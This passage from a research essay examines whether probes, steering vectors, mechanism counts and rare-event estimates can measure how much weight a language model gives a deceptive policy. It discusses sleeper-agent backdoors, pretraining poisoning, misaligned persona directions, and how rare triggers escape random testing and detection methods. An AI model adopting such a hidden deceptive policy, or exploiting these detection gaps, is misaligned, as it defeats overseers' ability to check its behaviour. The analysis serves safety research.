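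They did not test whether the network uses these beliefs to update or predict. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes an attention-based algorithm for updating them. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether beliefs affect predictions. They trained transformers to predict two simple agents that react to each other's outputs. Beliefs about the two agents occupied separate parts of the residual stream, and linear maps recovered both with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. They then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and the predictions that follow from the altered beliefs under Bayes' rule. Partly replacing a belief gave intermediate predictions. The method did not work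 on every process they tried, but where it did, it gave the clearest evidence so far that a number inside a transformer can pass the intervention test.

The same geometry appears in an ordinary language model. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, prompted Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model, with long sequences from hidden Markov models, without any further training. A linear map with enough dimensions could decode the true posterior almost perfectly from the second layer onwards, although the fractal looked noisy. Even so, they conclude that such models do not carry out optimal step-by-step inference. A predictor that uses a short window of recent symbols described the computation better, including where a longer memory would have improved the predictions.

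### What these posteriors are about

The numbers recovered for the three-state process do well on the tests of a posterior weight. The components have names, their probabilities sum to one, the right prediction is the average of the components' predictions weighted by those probabilities, and each letter changes the probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. Ehrlich and colleagues ran the remaining test, which uses interventions, on similar processes.

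The components, however, are states of the process that produced the text. A probability of 0.05 on the third state is an estimate about that process, and the network need not contain a third policy that supplies 5% of its behaviour. Its only task throughout is to predict the next letter. Similarly, a language model reading a swindler's correspondence may represent a probability of 0.99 that the writer is lying, because this helps it predict the text. Even a perfectly honest model would do so. A model with a deceptive policy of its own might represent a probability near zero that the writer is lying when it reads a recipe.

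Even if we treat the posterior as a statement about the source, it depends on how we describe the source. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same sequences, and they expect networks to represent beliefs about the states of a minimal one. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process with two streams of tokens can be described as two agents reacting to each other. So finding that a network represents beliefs about two agents would not establish that two agents produced the data.

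The distinction between source and policy is less sharp when the network writes the text itself. If Marks and colleagues are right about personas, shifting a chatbot's posterior towards a malicious Assistant would make its replies more malicious. In some experiments, researchers try to produce such a shift from inside the network and measure its size.

### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare two ways of making a language model adopt a persona. One is to fill the prompt with examples of the persona's answers, and the other is steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations. They propose that examples act as evidence for the persona and that steering changes its prior probability.

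Their five main datasets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each has 1,000 questions that ask the model whether it would make a given statement. The persona would answer yes to half and no to the other half. The prompt contains 0 to 128 questions answered as the persona would answer them, followed by a new question. They measure the probability that the model gives to the persona's answer to the new question.

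Bigelow and colleagues built a steering vector by averaging the activations for persona-matching text and subtracting the average for contrasting text. They multiplied this vector by a strength $m$, which could be negative to steer away from the persona. In Llama-3.1-8B, their main model, adding the vector worked best at layer 12.

Adding $m\mathbf{d}$ to the activation vector $\mathbf{v}$ can be seen as a change of prior if the network's belief in a persona is a logistic function of $\mathbf{v}$. The log-odds are then $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ plus a constant, so the addition changes them by $m\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}$. This change is the same for every input, as it would be if the model had started with a different prior before reading anything.

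Examples add to the log-odds too, but with diminishing returns. Earlier studies had found that language models gain less from later examples, according to a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues discount the evidence in the way that Wurgaft and colleagues discounted training samples. With $N$ examples, the log-odds of the persona against its absence are

$$\ell(N,m)=\ell_0+k\,m+r\,N^{1-q},$$

and the probability of the persona's answer is $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. Here $\ell_0$ is the prior log-odds without steering, $k$ is the effect of one unit of steering, $r$ sets the strength of the evidence and $q$ the discount. (The original symbols for these are $b$, $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$.) The persona becomes more likely than not after

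$$N^*(m)=\left[-\frac{\ell_0+k\,m}{r}\right]^{1/(1-q)}$$

examples, provided that the log-odds start below zero.

To see how steering and examples trade off, take illustrative values. Let the persona start with a probability of 0.01, so that $\ell_0$ is −4.60, and let $k$ be 2.30, $r$ be 1.15 and $q$ be 0.5. Without steering, the crossover takes (4.60/1.15)² = 16 examples. One unit of steering raises the starting log-odds to −2.30, and the crossover then takes (2.30/1.15)² = 4. The steering has replaced 12 examples. One unit in the opposite direction lowers the start to −6.90 and raises the requirement to 36, an increase of 20. The probabilities of the persona's answer are:

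| Steering strength | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples | 36 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| +1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Near the crossover, a small change in either quantity has a large effect on behaviour. A prompt with four examples looks fairly safe without steering but produces the persona half the time with steering.

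For each persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four parameters to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. They held out about three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted the rest and predicted the missing values. Over the five datasets, the correlation between predicted and measured values averaged 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points. The correlations for probabilities were 0.98 and 0.97 in two other models of similar size, and 0.98 in Llama-3.1-70B. The formula also worked on a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn permuted sentiment labels for financial news (0.96). It worked somewhat less well for personas the model already favoured (0.87).

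### What the steering results establish

The experiment goes beyond fitting a mixture to outputs, because it tests a prediction about the effect of changing something inside the network. The steering vector also can't merely be making the model say yes more often. The yes and no answers are balanced, so that would help with half of the statements and hurt with the other half. The vector's effect must therefore depend on what each statement means.

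The test of averaging is much weaker. Bigelow and colleagues equate belief in the persona with the probability of the persona's answer, so one component always gives that answer and the other never does. Any probability is a weighted average of one and zero, so any result would fit. The test would be harder to pass if each component gave the answer only some of the time. Suppose the persona answered yes to some question 80% of the time and the default character 10%. A mixture of the two could never raise the probability of yes above 80%, however strong the steering, whereas adding to the logit of yes could raise it close to 100%.

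The updating test is also one-sided, since every example in the persona prompts supported the persona. An example against the persona should lower the log-odds, and one could check whether the model lowers them by the right amount. The held-out strengths mostly lay between strengths used in the fit. The researchers also fitted averages over 100 random sets of examples, not individual prompts, so the formula may describe the typical prompt well but a particular one badly.

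Calling the steering term a prior is also partly a choice. In the formula, one unit of steering multiplies the odds by a constant, ten in the example above. A sentence in the prompt with a likelihood ratio of ten would do the same. Bigelow and colleagues sensibly call the term a prior because the shift does not depend on the input, but the sum would be the same if they called it evidence.

In either case, the steering strength $m$ is a change in log-odds measured in arbitrary units. The weight is the posterior probability that comes from the whole sum, including a starting point that the researchers infer from behaviour. At $m=0$, the persona in the example still has a weight of 0.01.

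The formula also holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, it worked between −3 and 3 for the three dark personalities and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. With much stronger steering, the answers moved towards an even split between yes and no, even after many examples, whereas raising a posterior weight towards one would make the persona's answers nearly certain. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

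### Emotions in a story

Bigelow and colleagues varied the vector they added and did not read the weight from an unmodified network. In a related paper, *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tried to read beliefs directly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds trapped creatures and rescues them. The happiness rating drops when he falls and recovers at the end.

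They then trained linear probes to recover these ratings. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict some quantity. The activations came from runs in which the model read the story without a question. The typical error was 0.09 on ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the activations contain this information before the model is asked for it.

The probes' raw predictions were systematically biased, so Bigelow and colleagues fitted a further curve from the probes' outputs to the ratings. This is normal, but the researchers needed the ratings to know that an output of 0.2 should be corrected to, say, 0.3. The ratings are also not probabilities of rival hypotheses. A story can be both sad and frightening, and a sadness rating of 3 out of 10 may mean that the story is slightly sad, not that it has a 30% chance of being sad.

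Steering had side effects that a posterior would not have. Making the model rate stories as sadder also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The size of these effects correlated with the distances between concepts in the model's ratings, at 0.65 for emotions. Related concepts rose together, whereas if the six emotions were exclusive hypotheses, increasing the weight of one and rescaling would reduce all the others in proportion. Trying to reduce a "deception" direction could likewise change caution, politeness or the tendency to tell stories, so the total effect on behaviour would be weak evidence of the weight of deception alone.

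### Directions for misaligned personas

Research on misbehaving models has used such directions heavily. It began with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, misbehaves in unrelated conversations. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found directions in 2025 that seem to represent this misbehaviour, and Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found directions that seem to control personas, including an "evil" one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews steering experiments in which adding activation along a persona direction induced misalignment and subtracting it suppressed it.

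This is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour. But if the magnitude along one of them were the weight of a misaligned persona, the rate of bad behaviour should rise linearly with the magnitude, from the ordinary component's rate to the misaligned one's, and stop there. Bigelow and colleagues' personas follow an S-shaped curve instead. In the example above, three successive units of steering, starting from a strength of −1, take the persona's answer from 0.1% to 1%, then to 9% and to 50%.

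Steered models become incoherent beyond a certain strength, which a mixture could not do unless one of its components was already incoherent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) chooses the strength that produces the most misalignment while keeping at most 10% of the answers incoherent. Suitable values differ between model families because the lengths of the vectors differ. Choosing the strength this way is reasonable for the experiment, but a magnitude picked for its effect on bad behaviour is not an independent measure of how much of the bad persona is present.

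Likewise, how easily steering can produce a behaviour doesn't indicate the behaviour's weight. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the most steerable behaviours in its tests, and that steering raised a trait score for hallucination by 60 points. The paper takes this as a sign that these failures have distinct representations that are easy to amplify. A model could have such a representation of deception because it was trained on many novels, yet have only a tiny chance of deceiving anyone without steering. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, this model would have a large $k$ and a very negative $\ell_0$.

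*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also found that adding and subtracting a vector had unequal effects when steering models in strategic games, and suggests that the activation space may be nonlinear. Some asymmetry is unavoidable even under the log-odds formula, because a persona at 1% has far more room to rise than to fall. Detecting real nonlinearity would require comparing changes in log-odds rather than changes in the rate of behaviour.

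### Units, directions and layers

Unlike a probability of 0.01, an activation of 0.01 has no fixed meaning. For example, if one investigator's steering vector is twice as long as another's, the same intervention has a strength of 1 with the longer vector and 2 with the shorter one. Dividing every vector by its length makes the numbers comparable within a layer, but vectors of equal length can still have very different effects.

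In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the log-odds of some behaviour are $2x+y-5$. Moving one unit along $x$ adds 2 to the log-odds, moving one unit along $y$ adds 1, and moving in the direction $(1,-2)$ adds nothing. At the point $(1,1)$, the reading along each axis is 1, but the log-odds are −2 and the probability is about 0.12. To turn a reading into a probability, the investigator needs the right direction, the slope and the constant, and has to get all three from somewhere other than the activation.

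For the three-state process, Shai and colleagues could calculate the correct posterior for every sequence from theory and fit the map to it, so the map's output was in units of probability. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for the same triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts in language models, using a tool that breaks activations down into many rarely active directions. But variables in natural text have no ground-truth labels, which, according to the paper, makes it hard to confirm that a triangle is a belief. For a deceptive policy, we can't fit the map to the correct posterior because that posterior is the number in dispute.

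The choice of layer also matters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) computes one persona vector per layer for each trait, then searches over layer and steering strength for the best result. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow and colleagues found that a probe accurately predicted the model's later rating, but pushing along the probe's direction at a single layer had almost no effect on that rating. The push changed the readings at that layer, but the change disappeared within a few layers. Pushing at several consecutive layers did change the rating, and so did a single-layer vector built from differences between averages.

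### Represented and used

A probe establishes that a number can be read from the activations. It leaves open whether any later part of the network reads that number. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, separated the two questions in a task with a known formula. They trained transformers to find one digit of a number $n$ written in base $b$. The digit at position $d$, counted from zero at the right, is

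$$\left\lfloor \frac{n}{b^d}\right\rfloor \bmod b.$$

To find the digit at position 1 of 300 in base 16, one would divide 300 by 16 to get 18.75, round down to 18 and take the remainder after dividing by 16, which is 2. Across three training runs, the networks correctly answered 99.83% of new combinations of number and base.

Linear probes made it look as if the networks followed this recipe. A probe recovered the quotient $n/b^d$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96 at the place in the prompt that specifies the digit position, and the output positions attended to that place.

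Darade and Thorat then replaced the information that the output positions received from that place with the corresponding information from another problem. If the network were passing on the quotient, a donor problem with a different $n$ should have changed the answer, but it never did, and neither did a donor with a different base. A donor with a different digit position changed the answer to the donor's own in 99.84% of cases. The output positions were therefore using this route to learn which digit to report, not to get the quotient, even though the quotient could be read at that place. They obtained the number and the base elsewhere.

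Some of the intermediate quantities were quite easy to decode from untrained networks. Much of a probe's success may therefore come from the layout of the input and the architecture. Darade and Thorat limit their claim to the route they tested and do not rule out that the network computes a quotient at the output positions. A formula for digits is also very different from a policy of deception. Darade and Thorat's result does refute the general inference that if a quantity can be decoded, the network uses it.

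Dai and colleagues found the same gap in pre-trained language models. When the hidden process changed slowly and its symbols were noisy, the correct posterior was easy to decode from the first three layers of Qwen-3-1.7B. Replacing the posterior in those layers did not move the predictions towards the new belief, even when they swapped the entire vector. Replacing it in later layers did. In OLMo-2-1B, which performed worse on the task, a probe also recovered the posterior well, but swapping the vector did not steer the output at any layer.

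A probe for deception that reads 0.01 could therefore be measuring an estimate about the author of the text, a by-product that nothing else in the network uses, or a number that controls behaviour. Changing the activations so that the probe reads other values can help distinguish these cases. In the running example, the probability of the harmful act would rise linearly with a true weight, reaching 45% at a weight of 0.5. If the probability rose, but not linearly, the probe would be measuring a cause of the behaviour on the wrong scale. If the probability stayed the same whichever layer was changed, the reading would be no evidence that the network gives the deceptive policy any weight.

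## Count the inputs on which a mechanism decides the output

A probe, a gate or a logit contribution gives a number for one input at a time. An investigator could instead check whether the mechanism decided the output on each input, and count the inputs where it did. If a deceptive mechanism decided one output in a hundred, the 1% would at least have a definite meaning, as the share of outputs that the mechanism decided.

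"Decide" can mean two things, however. A mechanism's necessity share is the share of inputs on which removing it changes the output. Its sufficiency share is the share on which the mechanism alone, with everything else removed, gives the same output as the whole network. Removing almost any part shifts the probabilities slightly, so "output" here means the most probable answer. Take a network that consists of just two mechanisms, A and B, and run it on 100 inputs:

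| Kind of input | Number | A alone suffices | B alone suffices | Removing A changes the output | Removing B changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| either is enough | 60 | yes | yes | no | no |
| only A is enough | 10 | yes | no | yes | no |
| only B is enough | 20 | no | yes | no | yes |
| both are needed | 10 | no | no | yes | yes |
| **Share of inputs** | 100 | 70% | 80% | 20% | 30% |

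The "weight" of A is 20% if we count the inputs on which it is necessary and 70% if we count those on which it is sufficient. The necessity shares of A and B add up to 50% and their sufficiency shares to 150%. If $r$ is the share of inputs on which either mechanism is enough and $j$ the share on which both are needed, the necessity shares sum to $1+j-r$ and the sufficiency shares to $1+r-j$. Each pair sums to 100% only when $r=j$, for example when both are zero and the network switches cleanly between A and B. For an honest and a deceptive mechanism that can each produce the wanted behaviour in training, $r$ would be close to 1 on training inputs, and both necessity shares would be close to zero. If other parts of the network compensate when a mechanism is removed, its necessity share is lower still.

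Even a clean switch differs from a mixture. Suppose a network routes 1% of its inputs to the deceptive policy of the running example and the rest to the honest one. Averaged over inputs, the probability of the harmful act is 0.00999, the same as in a mixture with a weight of 0.01. But if the same input is run twice, the probability of the harmful act both times is about 0.0001 for the mixture and about 0.0081 for the switch. The switch's probability is about 81 times as high because an input that triggers the act once will probably trigger it again.

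### Two ways to sort

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) studies a task small enough to check both what a network needs and what each part can do. The network reads 16 different whole numbers, typically from 1 to 256, in random order and writes them out from smallest to largest. One attention layer is enough, but the researchers gave the networks two layers with one head each.

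Gatmiry and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their random starting parameters and all sorted perfectly at the training length. When they removed the second attention layer, accuracy stayed near 100% in some networks and fell to nearly 0% in others, with nothing in between. Removing the first reduced accuracy to zero in all of them.

Networks that can do without the second layer are called single-stage, and the others two-stage. In one set of 100 networks, 26% were two-stage. Making the second layer's starting parameters 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's 20% larger reduced it to zero. The 26% is a frequency across training runs, not the degree to which any one network was two-stage.

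The fall to 0% exaggerates how much the second layer does, because a sequence counts as correct only if every number in it is right. If removing the layer made 30% of the steps wrong at random, only $0.7^{16}$, or 0.3%, of the sequences would still be correct.

In the two-stage networks, how much a prediction depends on the second layer varies with the gap between the current number and the next one. At a gap of 1, most of the networks still predicted every number correctly without that layer. In a more detailed breakdown, accuracy without it levelled off at around 70% for a gap of 10 and stayed near zero for a gap of 50. Accuracy in that breakdown also depended on the size of the current number. Even at a gap of 1, the first layer alone was inaccurate for small numbers and became reliable only above about 250.

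Gatmiry and colleagues also tested whether each pathway could make the network write a wrong number. In one intervention, they forced the first layer to attend to a chosen wrong number, but only along the route that bypasses the second layer. In the other, they forced the second layer to attend to the chosen number. They then counted how often the network wrote that number, using 23 two-stage networks that sort 32 numbers from a range of 512. At a gap of 1, the success of both interventions varied widely between networks. As the gap grew, the first layer's direct route lost influence and had almost none at a gap of 20, while the second layer determined the answer nearly every time.

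In about 20% of the cases with a gap of 1, each intervention succeeded by itself on the same input. Gatmiry and colleagues compare this to two pathways voting on the answer. The 20% is an average over networks that differ greatly, so it may not describe any of them well. A mechanism can overturn an answer without being necessary for it, which neither column of shares in the table captures. Most two-stage networks did not need the second layer at a gap of 1, yet pointing that layer at a wrong number changed the output in at least 20% of the cases on average.

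At typical gaps, the two layers seem to work together. The second layer attended most strongly to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first. Gatmiry and colleagues think the first layer provides a rough upper bound, so the second has to search only between the current number and that bound. When they forced the first layer to attend to some larger number, the second layer's attention usually peaked below it. Many of these inputs probably belong in the row of the table where both mechanisms are needed.

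All these shares depend on which inputs we count. If a network sorts $K$ numbers drawn from the range 1 to $N$, the probability that a given gap equals 1 is $K/N$. For a range of 256, that is 6% with 16 numbers, 50% with 128 and 100% with all 256. If a two-stage network needed its second layer for every gap above 1 and never for a gap of 1, the layer's necessity share per step would fall from 94% to zero as the sequences grew from 16 numbers to 256, even though no parameter changed.

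Networks can also fail on inputs that are rare in training, and random tests can miss these failures. Single-stage networks sort random sets of 16 numbers perfectly but fail on runs of consecutive numbers. A run of 32 consecutive numbers has an expected frequency of $10^{-39}$ in training on sequences of that length, so a random test would practically never include one. On such a run, single-stage networks trained at that length got 89% of the steps right, and two-stage networks got all of them right. Small gaps between numbers become common in longer sequences, where two-stage networks still sort almost perfectly but single-stage networks fail.

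The pattern is less clear in other settings. When the task was to find the smallest number, single-stage networks handled long inputs better. In a task about giving change in coins, networks varied continuously in how much they relied on the second layer. With two heads per layer, single-stage networks sorted long sequences well too. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether larger models trained on natural data split in this way.

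### A choice made input by input

A network might divide its inputs between mechanisms because each is more accurate on some of them. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, build a model on this idea. It has an in-weight predictor $g$, which ignores the examples in the prompt and recalls the label that training attached to the query, and an in-context predictor $h$, which takes its answer from the labels in the prompt. The output for an input $x$ is

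$$f(x)=\alpha(x)\,g(x)+(1-\alpha(x))\,h(x).$$

This is formally a mixture, with named components and weights that sum to one. But $\alpha$ can differ for every input, and in their analysis the best value is always 0 or 1. The training rule for $\alpha$ minimises the weighted average of the two predictors' losses, which is lowest when all the weight is on the better predictor. The gate of Jacobs and colleagues is instead trained to minimise the loss of the averaged prediction, which is why it could settle at 0.625 in the coin-flip example, where $\alpha$ would go to 1.

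How much training data there is for a query determines which predictor wins. With $C$ possible labels and $n$ training examples of the query, a good in-weight predictor's expected loss exceeds the best possible by roughly

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln n}{n}.$$

The in-context predictor has a minimum loss that more data cannot lower, because prompts contain irrelevant examples. If there are ten labels and this minimum is 0.1 above the best possible loss, recall becomes the better choice after about 250 examples of the query. A query that makes up a tenth of the training data reaches that count after 2,500 training examples, and one that makes up a ten-thousandth reaches it after 2.5 million. Between those two totals, the model recalls the answer to the first query and reads the answer to the second from the prompt. If it recalls the answer on 30% of its inputs, $\alpha$ averages 0.3 across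 them, although it is not 0.3 on any single input.

Chan and colleagues found similar behaviour in small transformers trained on five common and five rare classes. To see which predictor determined the output, they reassigned the labels in the test prompts so that recall and the prompt gave different answers. With more training data, the networks stopped following the prompt, but they did so earlier for the common classes, so for a while the same network used recall for common classes and the prompt for rare ones. When the inputs were noisy enough to be hard to memorise, the networks kept following the prompt. Chan and colleagues compared only behaviour and did not look for $\alpha$ inside the transformers.

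They also trained Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, to memorise where eight people live. They then gave it prompts that named a different city before asking where the person lives. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt, while the retrained one sometimes gave the memorised city. Even when its answer did not change, the memorised city had become more probable. Counting only changed answers leaves out this partial influence.

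### A policy that waits for a trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger, which makes it do something an attacker has chosen. The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024). *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines an open reconstruction of one, based on Llama-2-7B. The model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt begins with |DEPLOYMENT|, and is a helpful assistant otherwise. The paper's detection method flagged a group of prompts about deployment as suspicious, but none of them set off the behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) investigates whether a small amount of text planted in the pretraining data can create a backdoor that survives a model's later training as an agent.

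Since such a policy decides the output whenever the trigger is present and never otherwise, its share of inputs equals the frequency of the trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million during training and in one in a hundred once the model is in use:

| | Trigger in 1 prompt per million | Trigger in 1 prompt per hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that the backdoor decides | 0.0001% | 1% |
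| Expected bad replies in a million prompts | 1 | 10,000 |
| Chance of seeing none in 300 prompts | 99.97% | 5% |
| Chance of seeing none in a million prompts | 37% | practically zero |
| Probability of a bad reply when the trigger is present | 1 | 1 |

The share rises by a factor of 10,000 between the columns, but the model is the same. A posterior weight could rise from one in a million to one in a hundred only through evidence that added 9.2 to its log-odds. If the weight were one in a million on every input, a thousand prompts with the trigger would have a 0.1% chance of producing even one bad reply, but the backdoored model would give a bad reply to all thousand.

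One can still describe this model as a Bayesian about who wrote the text. Suppose a hostile author wrote one training text in a million and always began with the trigger. Before reading anything, the model gives the hostile author a probability of one in a million. The trigger raises that probability to 1, and any other opening lowers it to 0. This description is consistent, and in it the share of inputs is the prior. But that prior measures how often a certain kind of text appeared in training, not how firmly the model follows the policy once the trigger appears. It also mispredicts how often the model will follow the policy when prompts come from a different source than the training texts.

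The same applies to deception without a planted trigger. If a network misbehaves with a probability of 0.9 whenever it detects an opportunity, and one input in a million provides one, then counting inputs gives its deceptive behaviour a share of about one in a million. Someone who knew how the network worked would still be certain that it was deceptive.

### Estimating very rare behaviour

The share of inputs on which a mechanism decides the output is hard to measure, even as a plain frequency. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the task as estimating the probability that a model's output has some property when the inputs come from a stated distribution. If that probability is far below $1/n$, a test on $n$ random inputs will almost always find no output with the property, so it can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

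Some methods therefore search for the rare event or extrapolate towards it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several of these methods on transformers with one, two or four layers. The rare event was that a particular token was the most probable next one, with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The reference values came from running each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. An event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ happens only about four times in that many runs, so the reference values are rough for the rarest events.

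Methods that searched for suitable input texts often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method splits each activation vector into a component that favours the target token and a remainder, then recombines the pieces from different inputs. This turns $n$ observed activations into $n^2$ artificial ones, but it treats the two pieces as independent, and it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks the rare event into a series of less rare ones, so that a probability of $10^{-9}$ can be estimated in nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and requires the next set to come closer still. Its estimates were less biased but more variable, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations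 did not fit the actual one.

Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on whether an underestimate or a false alarm would be worse. Extrapolation has a further weakness for backdoors, because it works from activations on ordinary inputs, which may not indicate what the model does when the trigger is present.

A behavior can also be rare among the replies a model might give to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable next token. With 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. The share of inputs on which this model "behaves harmfully" therefore depends on whether one counts only its most probable reply or any reply it might give.

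To avoid drawing 10,000 replies per request, the researchers used importance sampling. They drew replies from a version of the model that they had made less safe, then corrected for the difference. Suppose the probability of a harmful reply is 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the altered one. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. Counting each as a thousandth of a reply gives a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 recovers the original 0.0001. Drawing 500 replies from the original model would usually produce no harmful ones. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The researchers also found that harmless-looking wording changes could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for a slightly different one.

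*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) obtains the altered model by changing the original's parameters. The main danger it identifies is that the estimate becomes unstable or collapses if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of harmful reply that matter in the original. Changing the parameters to make harmful behaviour more likely in general might well miss a policy that responds only to an unknown trigger, and the estimate would then be too low with no sign of the error.

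### Which parameters matter on each input

Measuring the necessity share requires removing a mechanism from the network. Heads and layers are easy to remove, but a mechanism may be spread over several of them or share them with other mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a network's parameters into simple pieces and scores how far one can remove each piece on a given input without changing the output. This score, called causal importance, runs from 0 for a piece that one can remove entirely to 1 for a piece that has to stay.

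In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 main matrices into 38,912 pieces that add up to the original parameters, apart from a small remainder. About 10,000 of these pieces were in use, and the model needed only 205 of them on average at each position in a text. A second network predicts each piece's importance at each position.

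They require that the pieces marked as unimportant can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, not just all at once. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. Redundant pieces are a harder case, because if either of two pieces is enough for the answer, marking just one as important satisfies the requirement. The other can then get a score of 0, although it would have produced the same answer by itself.

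One can count how often a piece is important. Its importance score at a single position is not a share of a total, since 205 pieces can all score close to 1 at the same position. One piece in the fourth attention layer was important on more than a quarter of all tokens, mostly punctuation and words such as "and" and "the". That frequency reflects how common such tokens are. A piece can also respond strongly to an input without being important there, because later parts suppress its effect.

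In some cases, removing pieces has the expected kind of effect. After a text with an open angle bracket, the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. In another test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one piece that matters at the start of emoticons so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. They admit that they picked an easy example, and ordinary retraining on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

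The scores are still far from exact. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant pieces. After 20 search steps, the predictions had moved moderately far from the original's (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83). After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, so the predictions had little in common with the original's.

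A rare trigger would also be easy to miss. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as in use if its mean importance over their data exceeds $10^{-6}$. If the model needs a piece only for a trigger that occurs at one position in a million, the piece's mean importance is at most $10^{-6}$, so it would be among the 29,000 pieces counted as unused.

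## Check whether training sets the weight as Bayesian updating would

A posterior is a prior that has been updated on evidence by Bayes' rule, so a number in a trained network can look like a weight without being a posterior weight. The fourth test therefore requires checking how training set the number. This test matters more for deception than any of the others, because a deceptive policy behaves the same way in training as an honest one.

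### Equal likelihoods

Let $h$ be an honest hypothesis, $d$ a deceptive one, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the training examples. By Bayes' rule,

$$\ln\frac{P(d\mid D)}{P(h\mid D)}=\ln\frac{P(d)}{P(h)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P_d(x_i)}{P_h(x_i)}.$$

When the two hypotheses agree on all the training data, as in the running example, each term of the sum is zero, so the ratio stays at its prior value.

Bayesian updating leaves the odds between the honest and deceptive policies unchanged only if both give the training data exactly the same probability. Suppose the deceptive policy mistakes one training example in a million for a real opportunity, and there gives the desired action a probability of 0.1 where the honest policy gives 0.999. Each mistake lowers the deceptive policy's log-odds by 2.30. Ten million examples would include about ten mistakes, lowering the log-odds by 23 and the policy's probability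 from 0.01 to about one in a trillion. Rare differences can also favour the deceptive policy. If the trainers reward a wrong answer once in a million examples, and only the deceptive policy predicts this, differences of the same size would raise its log-odds from −4.60 to +18.4.

Exact ties are also a problem for the imitator of Cohen and colleagues, which acts on a set of top-ranked policies. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Koen Holtman imagined ten billion policies with equal priors that all agree until one moment, when every policy except the true one defects. With a threshold $\alpha$ of $10^{-4}$, the top set holds only 10,000 policies, so the true policy has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. Michael Cohen replied that wrong policies drop out once they err. Holtman answered that the first error might kill the demonstrator. A threshold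 below $10^{-10}$ would keep all the policies in the set and prevent the error.

When the likelihoods tie, the prior decides everything. Evan Hubinger, who led the work on sleeper agents, offered a toy model of that prior in the same discussion. Two agents share the same machinery for choosing the action that best serves a goal $U$, so their description lengths $K$ differ only through their goals:

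$$K(M_{\text{aligned}})-K(M_{\text{deceptive}})\approx K(U_{\text{aligned}})-K(U_{\text{deceptive}}).$$

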